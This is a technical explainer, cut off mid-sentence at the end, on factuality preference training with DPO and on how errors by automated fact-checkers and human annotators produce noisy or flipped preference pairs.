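# Verifier errors, label noise and pair thresholds in factuality preference training

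## How automated fact checks become preference pairs

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution learnt from a large body of writing. Its answers usually read well but often mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such a mixture within 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT.

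Factuality preference training is a way to reduce the false claims in a model's answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, an automated fact-checker scores each one, and further training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable relative to the lower-scoring ones. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach and built its training data without human labels. In its tests on biographies, the approach raised the share of correct claims from 57% to 81% for Llama-1 7B, an open model from Meta. Those shares came from the same kind of automated count that had ranked the training answers.

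Cost is the main reason for automating the check. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography that people verified. Tian and colleagues trained on ten biographies of each of 296 people. At that price, human verification would have cost nearly $12,000 for one small experiment.

### From one prompt to one pair

The table shows two of the answers that Tian and colleagues print for the prompt "Write a biography of Mukesh Ambani", the Indian industrialist, each cut down to five claims. These answers come from two differently trained versions of the model, whereas in a real run both would come from the same model, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. The labels are those a careful reader with a current Wikipedia article would give, not a verifier's output.

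| Claims in response A | Label | Claims in response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambani was born in 1957 | supported | Ambani was born on 19 April 1957 | supported |
| His birthplace is Mumbai | not supported | His birthplace is Aden, Yemen | supported |
| His father is Dhirubhai Ambani | supported | He is Dhirubhai Ambani's eldest son | supported |
| He has a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering from Stanford | not supported | He lives in Mumbai | supported |
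| He chairs Reliance Industries | supported | His net worth is US$27.4 billion | not supported |
| **Factual precision** | 3/5 = 0.60 | **Factual precision** | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Four operations produce such a table. A language model first splits the answer into claims, short statements that a reader could check one at a time (extraction). A search system then fetches passages that bear on each claim (retrieval). Another model reads the claim beside the passages and labels it supported or not supported (judgement). Finally the program reduces the labels to one number (aggregation). The search system and the judging model together make up the verifier. The number is the response's factual precision, which Min and colleagues define for a response $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a source of knowledge $C$ as

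$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The definition concerns whether a particular source supports a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. The net worth in response B was once a Forbes figure, but an article with a newer figure no longer supports it.

Response B scores 0.20 higher than A, so B becomes the chosen response and A the rejected one. Ten samples per prompt give 45 possible pairs, and Tian and colleagues kept every pair with unequal scores. Later pipelines use the same method with stronger components. For example, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) also samples ten answers per prompt, but its verifier, VeriScore, looks for evidence through Google Search.

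### What training does with a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works directly on such pairs. It rests on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which gives every response a hidden reward and makes the probability that one response beats another a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. The loss is

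$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma(h)\big], \qquad h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The model being trained has parameters $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to a response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy, usually of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probabilities produces the same margin.

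The margin $h$ measures how much further the model has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so $h = 0$ and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as $h$ grows. Its gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

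A training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight $\sigma(-h)$ sets how strong the push is. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the margin $h$ reaches 2, and 0.88 when the margin is −2, meaning the model favours the rejected response. Pairs that the model ranks against their labels therefore get the most weight.

This loss acts on whole responses, so the step on the Ambani pair makes all of B more probable, including the stale net worth, and all of A less probable, including the correct name of his father. The loss also does not include the verifier's scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.80 and 0.60 the same as a pair scored 0.61 and 0.60.

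### Where errors enter

A verifier can make two kinds of error. In a false support, it labels a false claim supported, and in a false rejection, it labels a true claim not supported. Min and colleagues found both in claims about the Canadian architect Samuel Oboh. Several of their verifiers accepted the unsupported claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Another, which turned each claim into a question and compared answers, rejected the true claim that he is an architect because it had answered the question about his job with "Vice President".

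False support is the more worrying error if the aim is to stop a model from making things up, and it is common. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026) tested five existing search-based verifiers on a human-labelled benchmark and found that they accepted between 36% and 66% of the unsupported claims.

Some errors arise when claims are extracted, before any are checked. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) say that extracted claims should follow from the text, cover everything checkable in it, and include enough context. They illustrate missing context with a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier may find that he opposes regulation in health care and reject the claim, even though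 it was true in its original context.

Gross mistakes of this kind seem to be rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two readers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the response and 13 that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026) reports a similar check of veterinary answers, which found faults in 11 of 120 segments. Correcting them hardly changed the scores.

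There is less agreement on how finely to divide a sentence into claims. Min and colleagues' annotators split 18% of the machine-made claims and merged 34%. Because factual precision is a fraction of the claims, splitting or merging them can change the score even when every label is correct. Suppose the extractor divides the degree claim in response A into three: that Ambani attended Stanford, that he studied chemical engineering, and that he has a bachelor's degree from Stanford. Only the first two are true. Response A now scores 5/7, or 0.71, and the gap to B shrinks from 0.20 to 0.09. Leaving the claim whole risks the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which the system accepts a claim with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them.

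Retrieval fails when the decisive passage never reaches the judging model. Min and colleagues sorted 30 verifier errors by hand and found this was the largest cause. In 70% of the errors, the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way. Some claims are hard to settle from a passage because, for example, showing that an actor did not appear in a film requires reading the whole article. The source can also be incomplete. Of 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, three proved to be true elsewhere on the web.

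Searching more text can make fact checks less accurate. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims twice, first against small sets of evidence selected by human annotators, then against full collections, which for the Wikipedia claims held about twenty million passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. Among the Wikipedia claims, the loss occurred on those the annotators had marked as undecidable, so the cause there was probably an abundance of related text rather than missing evidence.

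The judging model can make mistakes even when the system retrieves the right passage. One claim in the same study was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence that contradicts it, and the judging model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but its verdict field read "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, a safety rule changed it to "not enough information". A pipeline with two labels would count this as not supported, which happens to be correct. Without the rule, the claim would have been wrongly labelled as supported.

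Caution also causes errors, though. In the runs with small stores, the system marked 34 claims as lacking evidence although the annotators had given them a definite answer. The judging model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and the safety rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. A two-label pipeline would wrongly reject any such claim that is true. *Peerify* (2026) reports a similar pattern for claims in peer reviews of scientific papers. Of 150 errors sorted by hand, 83 occurred because the verifier had the correct passage but rejected the claim over a fine detail, and 54 because retrieval missed the passage. Min and colleagues found nearly the reverse balance, on a much smaller sample and with a 2023 model, so it would be unwise to assume that the same stage is always the weaker one.

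Combining checks of individual claims into one score adds a kind of error that even a perfect verifier would not remove. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that merges a football figure and a swimmer of the same name. The biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim individually, even though the man it describes never existed.

Factual precision also gives every claim the same weight and ignores what a response leaves out, so a short, safe answer can beat a more detailed one. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they used such scores directly as a training reward. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. That is a poor answer to reward because it strays from the question, but a pair that favours it may still be right about factuality.

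### Flipped pairs, ambiguous pairs and ties

Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts Mumbai as Ambani's birthplace in response A and wrongly rejects Aden in response B. Now A scores 4/5 and B scores 3/5, so the less factual response becomes the chosen one and training pushes the model towards the wrong city. This is a flipped pair, and the share of flipped pairs in the training set is the flip rate, $\epsilon$. Because of the weight in the gradient, a flipped pair pushes harder against the truer response the more firmly the model already favours it.

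With only the first of those mistakes, both responses score 4/5. Responses tie when their scores are equal or when a judge who compares them finds them equally good. As this example shows, responses with equal scores can still differ in factuality.

In an ambiguous pair, the true difference is too small or too disputed for anyone to trust the order. Min and colleagues describe one claim that causes this, that Gerhard Fischer invented the metal detector. He is widely known as its inventor, and the title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but the text shows that he commercialised an existing device. If two biographies differ only in whether they call him an inventor, careful people will disagree about which to rank higher.

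A flipped pair has a correct order that the data reverse, while an ambiguous pair has no order worth recording. Ties are visible in the scores, but flipped and ambiguous pairs are not. An ambiguous pair can have a wide score gap if a few verifier errors happen to favor the same response, and a flipped pair looks like any other pair.

### Why the right order might be enough

A preference pair records only which of two responses scored higher, so a verifier can get both scores badly wrong and still produce the right pair. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of false claims and never rejects a true one. On average, a response with a true precision of 0.60 will score 0.76, and one with a true precision of 0.80 will score 0.88. Both scores are far too high and the gap between them has narrowed, but their order is unchanged. The DPO loss has a similar property. Rafailov and colleagues show that preference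 probabilities stay the same when the rewards for all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount. A verifier that raises the score of every biography of Ambani by the same amount therefore does no harm.

This makes preference training look tolerant of verifier error, and figures from Min and colleagues show that the tolerance has limits. Human checkers gave biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-assisted PerplexityAI average scores of 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5. A verifier built on ChatGPT scored them 47.6, 65.1 and 72.3, which is too high each time but in the right order. One built on a small Llama model scored them 56.6, 75.4 and 71.6. It overrated ChatGPT by 17 points and PerplexityAI by almost nothing, so it wrongly ranked ChatGPT first. The ranking error came from this uneven leniency rather than from leniency itself.

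Training pairs differ from that comparison in two ways, one that reduces the effect of verifier errors and one that increases it. Both responses in a pair come from one model and concern one subject, so any verifier bias is more likely to affect their scores similarly. But the figures in that comparison are averages over many biographies, in which chance errors largely cancel, while a training pair compares two single responses. Before factuality training, the biographies Llama-1 wrote for Tian and colleagues contained about 26 claims each, so one wrong label would move a score by about four percentage points. The scores in many pairs may not differ by much more than that.

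## Verifiers compared with human annotators

The most direct way to test a verifier is to have people check the same claims. Min and colleagues did this for biographies, but they judged their verifiers largely by how close their average scores came to the human average. The best came within two percentage points. An average can hide many mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and a verifier wrongly accepts ten false claims and wrongly rejects ten true ones. Its estimate of factual precision is still 60%, the same as the human score, although a fifth of its labels are wrong.

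Errors can also cancel between subjects. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a new verifier with human labels on 400 long answers, 80 from each of five sources. Their score combines factual precision with how closely the number of supported claims matches the number annotators expected. The averages were close, at 0.780 for the verifier and 0.792 for the humans, but the verifier overrated biographies by 0.16 and underrated answers from HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions and essay tasks, by 0.11. For training pairs, average scores matter less than how often individual labels are wrong, and in which direction.

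### Four measures of agreement

Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that people label supported. Let $a$ be the share of those claims that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of the unsupported claims that it accepts. Then $b$ is the rate of false support and $1-a$ the rate of false rejection. Two common measures of a verifier's quality are

$$\text{raw agreement} = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b), \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a + (1-b)\big].$$

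Raw agreement depends on the mix of claims, while balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight whatever the mix. Cohen's kappa starts from the raw agreement $p_o$ and subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "supported" labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Predictive values are the shares of the verifier's acceptances and rejections that people confirm. For acceptances, this share is $\pi a / [\pi a + (1-\pi) b]$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of all claims that people accept, $a$ is the fraction of those claims that the verifier also accepts, and $b$ is the fraction of the claims people reject that the verifier accepts.

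These measures can rank different verifiers as best. The table shows the results for three hypothetical verifiers, each labelling 1,000 claims, 800 of which human annotators labelled as supported.

| | Accepts everything | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted ($a$) | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Unsupported claims accepted ($b$) | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 86% | 76% |
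| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Acceptances confirmed | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| Rejections confirmed | none made | 71% | 44% |

The strict verifier has the lowest raw agreement, below even the verifier that accepts every claim, but it has the highest balanced accuracy, and the claims it accepts are the most likely to be supported. More than half of its rejections are wrong because supported claims are four times as common as unsupported ones and it rejects a quarter of them. If half the claims were unsupported and the verifiers' error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would fall to 72.5% for the lenient verifier and rise to 77.5% for the strict one. Kappa would also become higher for the strict verifier, at 0.55 against 0.45.

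*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge on about 300 claims from answers about politics and current events. The judge agreed with the expert labels on 74% of the claims. A judge that labelled every claim supported would have agreed on about 80%, because the researchers chose the sample so that 20% of the claims were unsupported. However, the AI judge's balanced accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for a judge that labelled every claim supported.

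### Early comparisons: SAFE and VeriScore

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues argued that their verifier, SAFE, could outdo human annotators. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, and searches Google for evidence on the rest. It agreed with crowd workers on about 72% of claims. Wei and colleagues then relabelled 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 and the crowd workers right in 19.

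However, SAFE and the crowd workers used different evidence. The crowd workers' labels for Min and colleagues' biographies were based on Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. The paper's own researchers, who relabelled the disagreements, also searched the whole web. A crowd worker who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a claim would therefore count as wrong if evidence elsewhere showed the claim was true.

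A later experiment shows how much the source matters. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran one verifier twice on the same biography claims, once with web search results and once with passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote full-length biographies, the two runs gave the same verdict on only 73% to 76% of claims. The Wikipedia passages supported just two fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

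Changing the source therefore produced almost as much disagreement as Wei and colleagues found between SAFE and the crowd workers. Their result is good evidence that a web search can settle more claims than Wikipedia can, but much weaker evidence that SAFE reads a passage better than a person does. They also relabelled only disagreements, so they did not count mistakes that SAFE and the crowd workers shared. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) add in *VERISCORE* that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on biographies, though they meant it for many kinds of answer.

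In their own test, Song and colleagues gave human annotators and four language models the same claims and evidence. Three annotators labelled 320 claims from model answers on several kinds of task, reading up to ten Google search results for each claim. All three labelled the same 50 claims, and each labelled another 90 alone. They all agreed on 82% of the shared claims, and Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) was 0.73. Of the four models, GPT-4o came closest to the human labels.

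The annotators found 176 of the 320 claims supported and nine contradicted. The other 135 were inconclusive, nearly always because the search results did not cover some part of the claim. One such claim was that a journal had published a systematic review of sex differences in the effects of nicotine in 2019, but it did not identify the review. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one unsupported class. In this sample, about 94% of the claims in that class had not been shown to be false. A preference pair built from such labels may therefore favour the answer whose claims are easier to look up.

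### The 2026 audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore more thoroughly. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six versions of a language model, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to general factual questions. For each claim, the annotators read the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results. They could not use their own knowledge or search further.

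The annotators marked a claim as supported if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names and dates, as not supported if the evidence contradicted any part, and as undecidable otherwise. The comparison treats undecidable claims as unsupported, as VeriScore does. Both annotators marked 24 of the 300 as not claims. Elsewhere in the same study, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a musician's biography and labelled them supported.

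The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict on 84%, with a kappa of 0.65. The annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. These figures imply roughly the following counts for the 203 claims on which the annotators agreed.

| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported | Total |
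|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 118 | 4 | 122 |
| VeriScore rejects | 28 | 53 | 81 |

With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval is about 92% to 99% for the acceptances and about 55% to 75% for the rejections. The difference between them is much too large to be due to chance.

The 28 wrong rejections matter most here. In each case, both annotators found enough support in the search results, so VeriScore probably misjudged the evidence. When the search failed to retrieve support for a true claim, the annotators marked the claim undecidable, and the audit counts VeriScore's rejection as correct. VeriScore therefore probably rejects true claims at a higher rate than the audit suggests.

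Amatya and colleagues balanced their sample between accepted and rejected claims, and between claims that a language model had marked relevant and irrelevant to the question, so the 84% does not describe ordinary answers. The 97% and 65% apply better to ordinary answers, because each is calculated only among claims that received the same verdict from VeriScore.

We can use these two figures to estimate how VeriScore behaves on a normal mix of claims. Biographies from the model before factuality training contained 27.6 claims on average, and VeriScore accepted 12.0 of them (43%). On the general questions, it accepted 19.9 of 29.4 (68%). The estimates below assume that its acceptances and rejections are equally trustworthy in both settings.

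| | Biographies | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims VeriScore accepts | 43% | 68% |
| Claims people would support | 62% | 77% |
| Raw agreement | 79% | 87% |
| Supported claims rejected | 32% | 15% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 3% | 9% |

The assumption is strong, so the exact values are uncertain. They still show how a verifier can underestimate the factual precision of biographies by nearly 20 points even when the claims it accepts are almost always correct. They also show that its error rates change with the kind of question.

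The audit's consensus labels exclude the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest. VeriScore's labels matched one annotator's on 80% of claims and the other's on 75%, about as often as the two annotators' labels matched each other. The audit is therefore little evidence that a second careful reader would have done better overall. The annotators were authors of the study, and one of them revised some labels after a check found blanks and labels that broke the labelling rules.

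The gap in reliability between VeriScore's acceptances and rejections nearly disappeared when its evidence came from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search. On 142 claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections. The pattern of errors therefore depends on both the verifier and its evidence source, so an audit done with web search may not apply after a training pipeline switches to Wikipedia.

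The relevance labels showed a similar imbalance. A language model had marked some claims as irrelevant, such as general remarks about garden designers in a biography of a particular designer. The annotators agreed with the model on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it marked as irrelevant. A pipeline that uses such labels to filter claims before scoring would therefore discard many relevant ones.

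The system has to extract claims before it can assign these labels, and the extraction is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, fewer than half of the responses yielded identical lists of claims. Rerunning the pipeline could therefore reverse the ranking of two answers with similar scores.

Verifiers also sometimes count the same fact more than once. In one biography, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as separate supported claims. Wan and colleagues inspected 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from a single answer and found fault with 39. Many were repeats, such as one claim that a priori knowledge is justified by reason and another that it is justified by logic. One answer is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but repeated claims give some facts extra weight in the score.

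### How often verifiers accept unsupported claims

The audit suggests that VeriScore rarely accepts a claim it should reject, but Zheng and colleagues' comparison of verifiers on Wan and colleagues' human-labelled answers suggests almost the opposite. The table gives some of the comparison's results. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for supported claims and one for unsupported claims. Each score combines the share of claims in that class that the verifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

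| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| EAVer, trained by Zheng and colleagues | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 70.8 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 70.7 | 61% |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36% |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50% |

Fifty per cent is far above the 3% to 9% that follows from the audit. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, including the evidence behind the human labels. Amatya and colleagues' annotators saw only search results, so they counted a claim as unsupported whenever those results did not settle it. A verifier that reads similar results can recognise such cases fairly easily. Wan and colleagues designed their system to read whole web pages, which averaged about 7,000 words, because the snippets other verifiers use averaged only 24. If their annotators also drew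 on fuller evidence, they would have rejected some claims that a snippet seems to support.

The method of comparison could also matter. Each verifier extracts its own claims, so Zheng and colleagues matched them to the annotated ones by text similarity, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two claims about the same person that differ only in a date could be matched this way, and a verdict on one would then count as a verdict on the other. Zheng and colleagues also ran the older pipelines with GPT-4.1, which may not make the same mistakes as the models in Amatya and colleagues' setup.

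Wan and colleagues report that the benchmark's annotators removed 1.2 claims per answer, revised 0.9 and added 2.2, while about 15 stayed unchanged. These counts suggest that the annotators edited lists produced by Wan and colleagues' own verifier. People who correct a machine's list often leave most of it alone, so the benchmark probably favours that verifier over others that divide the text differently.

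The verifier matched the human labels on 93% of claims when the choice was between supported, unsupported and irrelevant, and on 85% when the exact label had to match. Agreement was lowest on biographies, at 88% and 69%, which is a reason for caution in factuality training because its training pairs often come from biographies.

These results show only that VeriScore's measured rate of false support can be a few per cent or about half, depending on the claims, the labels and the method of matching them. Running both kinds of human check on the same claims would show which of these differences affects the rate most.

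### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two verifiers with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they accept unsupported claims. In Zheng and colleagues' table, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost identical macro-F1, but GPT-4.1 accepted 61% of the unsupported claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 41%. Someone who wants training to discourage invented facts would have good reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

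*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five verifiers on 14 sets of human-labelled claims, most of them from summaries and answers written by language models. Each claim came with a document, and the verifier had to decide whether the document fully supported it, so the test measured only judgement, not retrieval.

Bespoke-7B, a small model trained for this task, and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly the same average balanced accuracy (77.4% and 76.2%), but they often labelled different claims unsupported. Godbole and Jia took the claims that at least one of the two had labelled unsupported and calculated the share that both had. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 sets and below 65% on nine. Two training sets, one built with each verifier, could therefore penalise quite different statements.

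The verifiers also erred in different directions. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-7B had nearly the reverse figures and the same balanced accuracy. At those rates, an answer with 70% of its claims supported would have an expected score of about 0.62 from GPT-4 Turbo and 0.47 from Bespoke-7B. This difference would do no harm if each verifier scored both answers in a pair, but it would if a pipeline compared one verifier's score with the other's.

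Neither verifier was consistently lenient or strict. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12 percentage points, while another verifier with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11. When Godbole and Jia counted a summary as supported only if every sentence was, these misestimates grew to 18 and 21 points. On summaries and answers from a different collection, all five verifiers tended to find too many errors, so a verifier's results on one kind of text do not reliably predict its results on another.

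Godbole and Jia found more encouraging results when they tested whether the verifiers could identify which of two language models made significantly fewer unsupported statements. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong in about 26% of the comparisons and Bespoke-7B in about 20%, but these errors were either missed significant differences or significant differences that the human labels did not show. When the human labels showed that one model was significantly better, no verifier ranked the other significantly higher. However, these comparisons used averages, in which many errors cancel.

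Some of the errors depended on how the claims were worded. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused much of the document's wording. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words. Even when both responses in a training pair concern the same subject, the one that stays closer to the source's wording may score higher without being more factual.

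Long documents cause a related problem. A verifier with a limited input has to split them into pieces and check the claim against each one, so it can miss support that is spread across two pieces. When Godbole and Jia forced Bespoke-7B to work this way on longer documents, it accepted claims about 6% less often. Splitting can therefore make a verifier reject supported claims that combine information, which are often the more useful parts of an answer.

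### When the human label is wrong

All these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, but people also make mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in 14 public collections of labelled claims. They first removed the statements that a language model judged unverifiable or plainly ambiguous, about 42% of the examples. They then assembled 1,749 claims from the rest, half labelled supported and half not.

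Four language models then checked each claim and explained their verdicts. If any model contradicted the human label, automated checks tested whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful. Two of the researchers re-examined the 344 claims for which the reasoning passed all three checks. They concluded that the original label was wrong for 117 claims (6.7% of the whole collection), that the claim was ambiguous for 159 (9.1%), and that the model was wrong for 68.

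These are minimum figures for the collection. The researchers would never have seen a wrong label that matched the verdicts of all four models, and the first filter had already removed many unclear statements. The procedure also favours language models, because it could correct only labels that differed from a language model's verdict. Seo and colleagues reduced this bias by leaving the four models out of the later ranking, but other models trained on similar text may produce similar verdicts.

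Most of the ambiguity came from missing context or from wording with more than one reasonable meaning. Another fifth depended on outside knowledge. In one case, a claim about the "Red Devils" was supported only if the reader knew this nickname for Manchester United. A tenth concerned numbers, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. Careful people can disagree about such claims. In their first round, the researchers agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 claims, all of which had been selected because they were disputed.

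The ranking of verifiers changed when Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, fell from second to fifth of nine even though its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, because other models gained more. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and its macro-F1 went from 72.7 to 85.4. On the ambiguous claims alone, MiniCheck matched the original labels far more often than o1 did, partly because a claim entered this group only if a large language model had contradicted its label.

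Experts can also find the task difficult. Wilde and colleagues recruited specialists with fact-checking experience, who searched for evidence themselves. The specialists reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts who agree on what governments have said may still disagree on whether it amounts to "most states".

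Labels also depended on the instructions annotators received. Wilde et al. told their experts to label a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and to label ambiguous claims true. Song et al. and Amatya et al. put unsettled claims in the unsupported class. The same claim can therefore receive opposite labels in two studies even if everyone reads the evidence the same way. A verifier built for one rule will appear too strict or too lenient when tested against the other.

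Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the NewsBench judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, they decided that the judge was right or that the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. In one case, an answer said that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The 60% figure combines clear expert errors with ambiguous cases, so we can't tell from it how often the experts were plainly wrong. The review also covered only claims that the judge had called false, so it could not find claims that the judge had wrongly accepted.

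Wrong human labels make good verifiers look worse than they are. Suppose a verifier is right on a share $c$ of claims, human labels are wrong on a share $m$, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. Measured agreement is then

$$c(1-m) + (1-c)\,m.$$

If $m$ is 6.7%, the figure from Seo and colleagues, a verifier that is right 95% of the time would agree with the labels on only 89% of claims, so its apparent error rate would be more than double the true one. Even a perfect verifier would agree on only 93.3%. The share of disagreements in which the human is wrong would rise with the verifier's accuracy, from about 22% for a verifier that is right 80% of the time to 58% for one that is right 95% of the time. Finding that disagreements with a good verifier are human mistakes therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were unusually careless.

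Verifier and annotator errors are often correlated. If a search result gives the wrong birthplace for someone, a verifier that reads it will accept the wrong claim, and an annotator who may use only the same result will confirm the verdict. Such shared mistakes count as agreement, so they make the verifier look better than it is. The annotators in the VeriScore audit worked only from the evidence they were given, so the 97% measures how reliably VeriScore recognises support in search results. The share of accepted claims that are true could be lower.

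## Calculating how claim errors flip a pair

An audit gives the verifier's error rates on single claims, but preference training uses the ranking of two whole responses. Calculating how often claim errors flip that ranking requires assumptions about how the errors are distributed, and the results change considerably when those assumptions are wrong.

### Why the gap shrinks

Let $p$ be a response's true precision, the share of its claims that are true. Let $s$ be the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the rate of false support. The expected observed precision $q$ is then

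$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same line for judges that mark whole answers right or wrong. It also shows that the observed score is too high when $p$ is below $f/(f+1-s)$ and too low when $p$ is above it.

For two responses that the verifier treats alike, the constant $f$ drops out of the difference:

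$$q_1 - q_2 = J\,(p_1 - p_2), \qquad J = s - f.$$

The expected gap is the true gap multiplied by $J$, known as Youden's index. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the scores carry no information about which response should rank higher, and below zero they tend to rank the wrong response higher. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with noisy checks, calls $J$ the verifier's net discriminative power and says that more training cannot help when $J$ is zero or negative.

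Lee and colleagues invert the line to recover an unbiased estimate, $(q-f)/J$. The estimate is useful for reporting a model's accuracy, but it does not fix a flipped preference pair, because if $J$ is positive and both scores go through the same correction, the higher score stays higher.

Shrinkage alone never reverses an order. Reversals need random error as well. A given response has a fixed set of claims, so the randomness lies in the verifier's labels. If the errors are independent, the variance of the observed precision over $n$ claims is

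$$\frac{p\,s(1-s) + (1-p)\,f(1-f)}{n}.$$

The standard deviation of the gap is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of claims, while the expected gap stays the same.

### Error rates from the audit

The examples below take their error rates from the VeriScore audit by Amatya and colleagues, in which people confirmed 97% of the verifier's acceptances and 65% of its rejections. If the verifier accepts 70% of claims, close to its share on general questions, then

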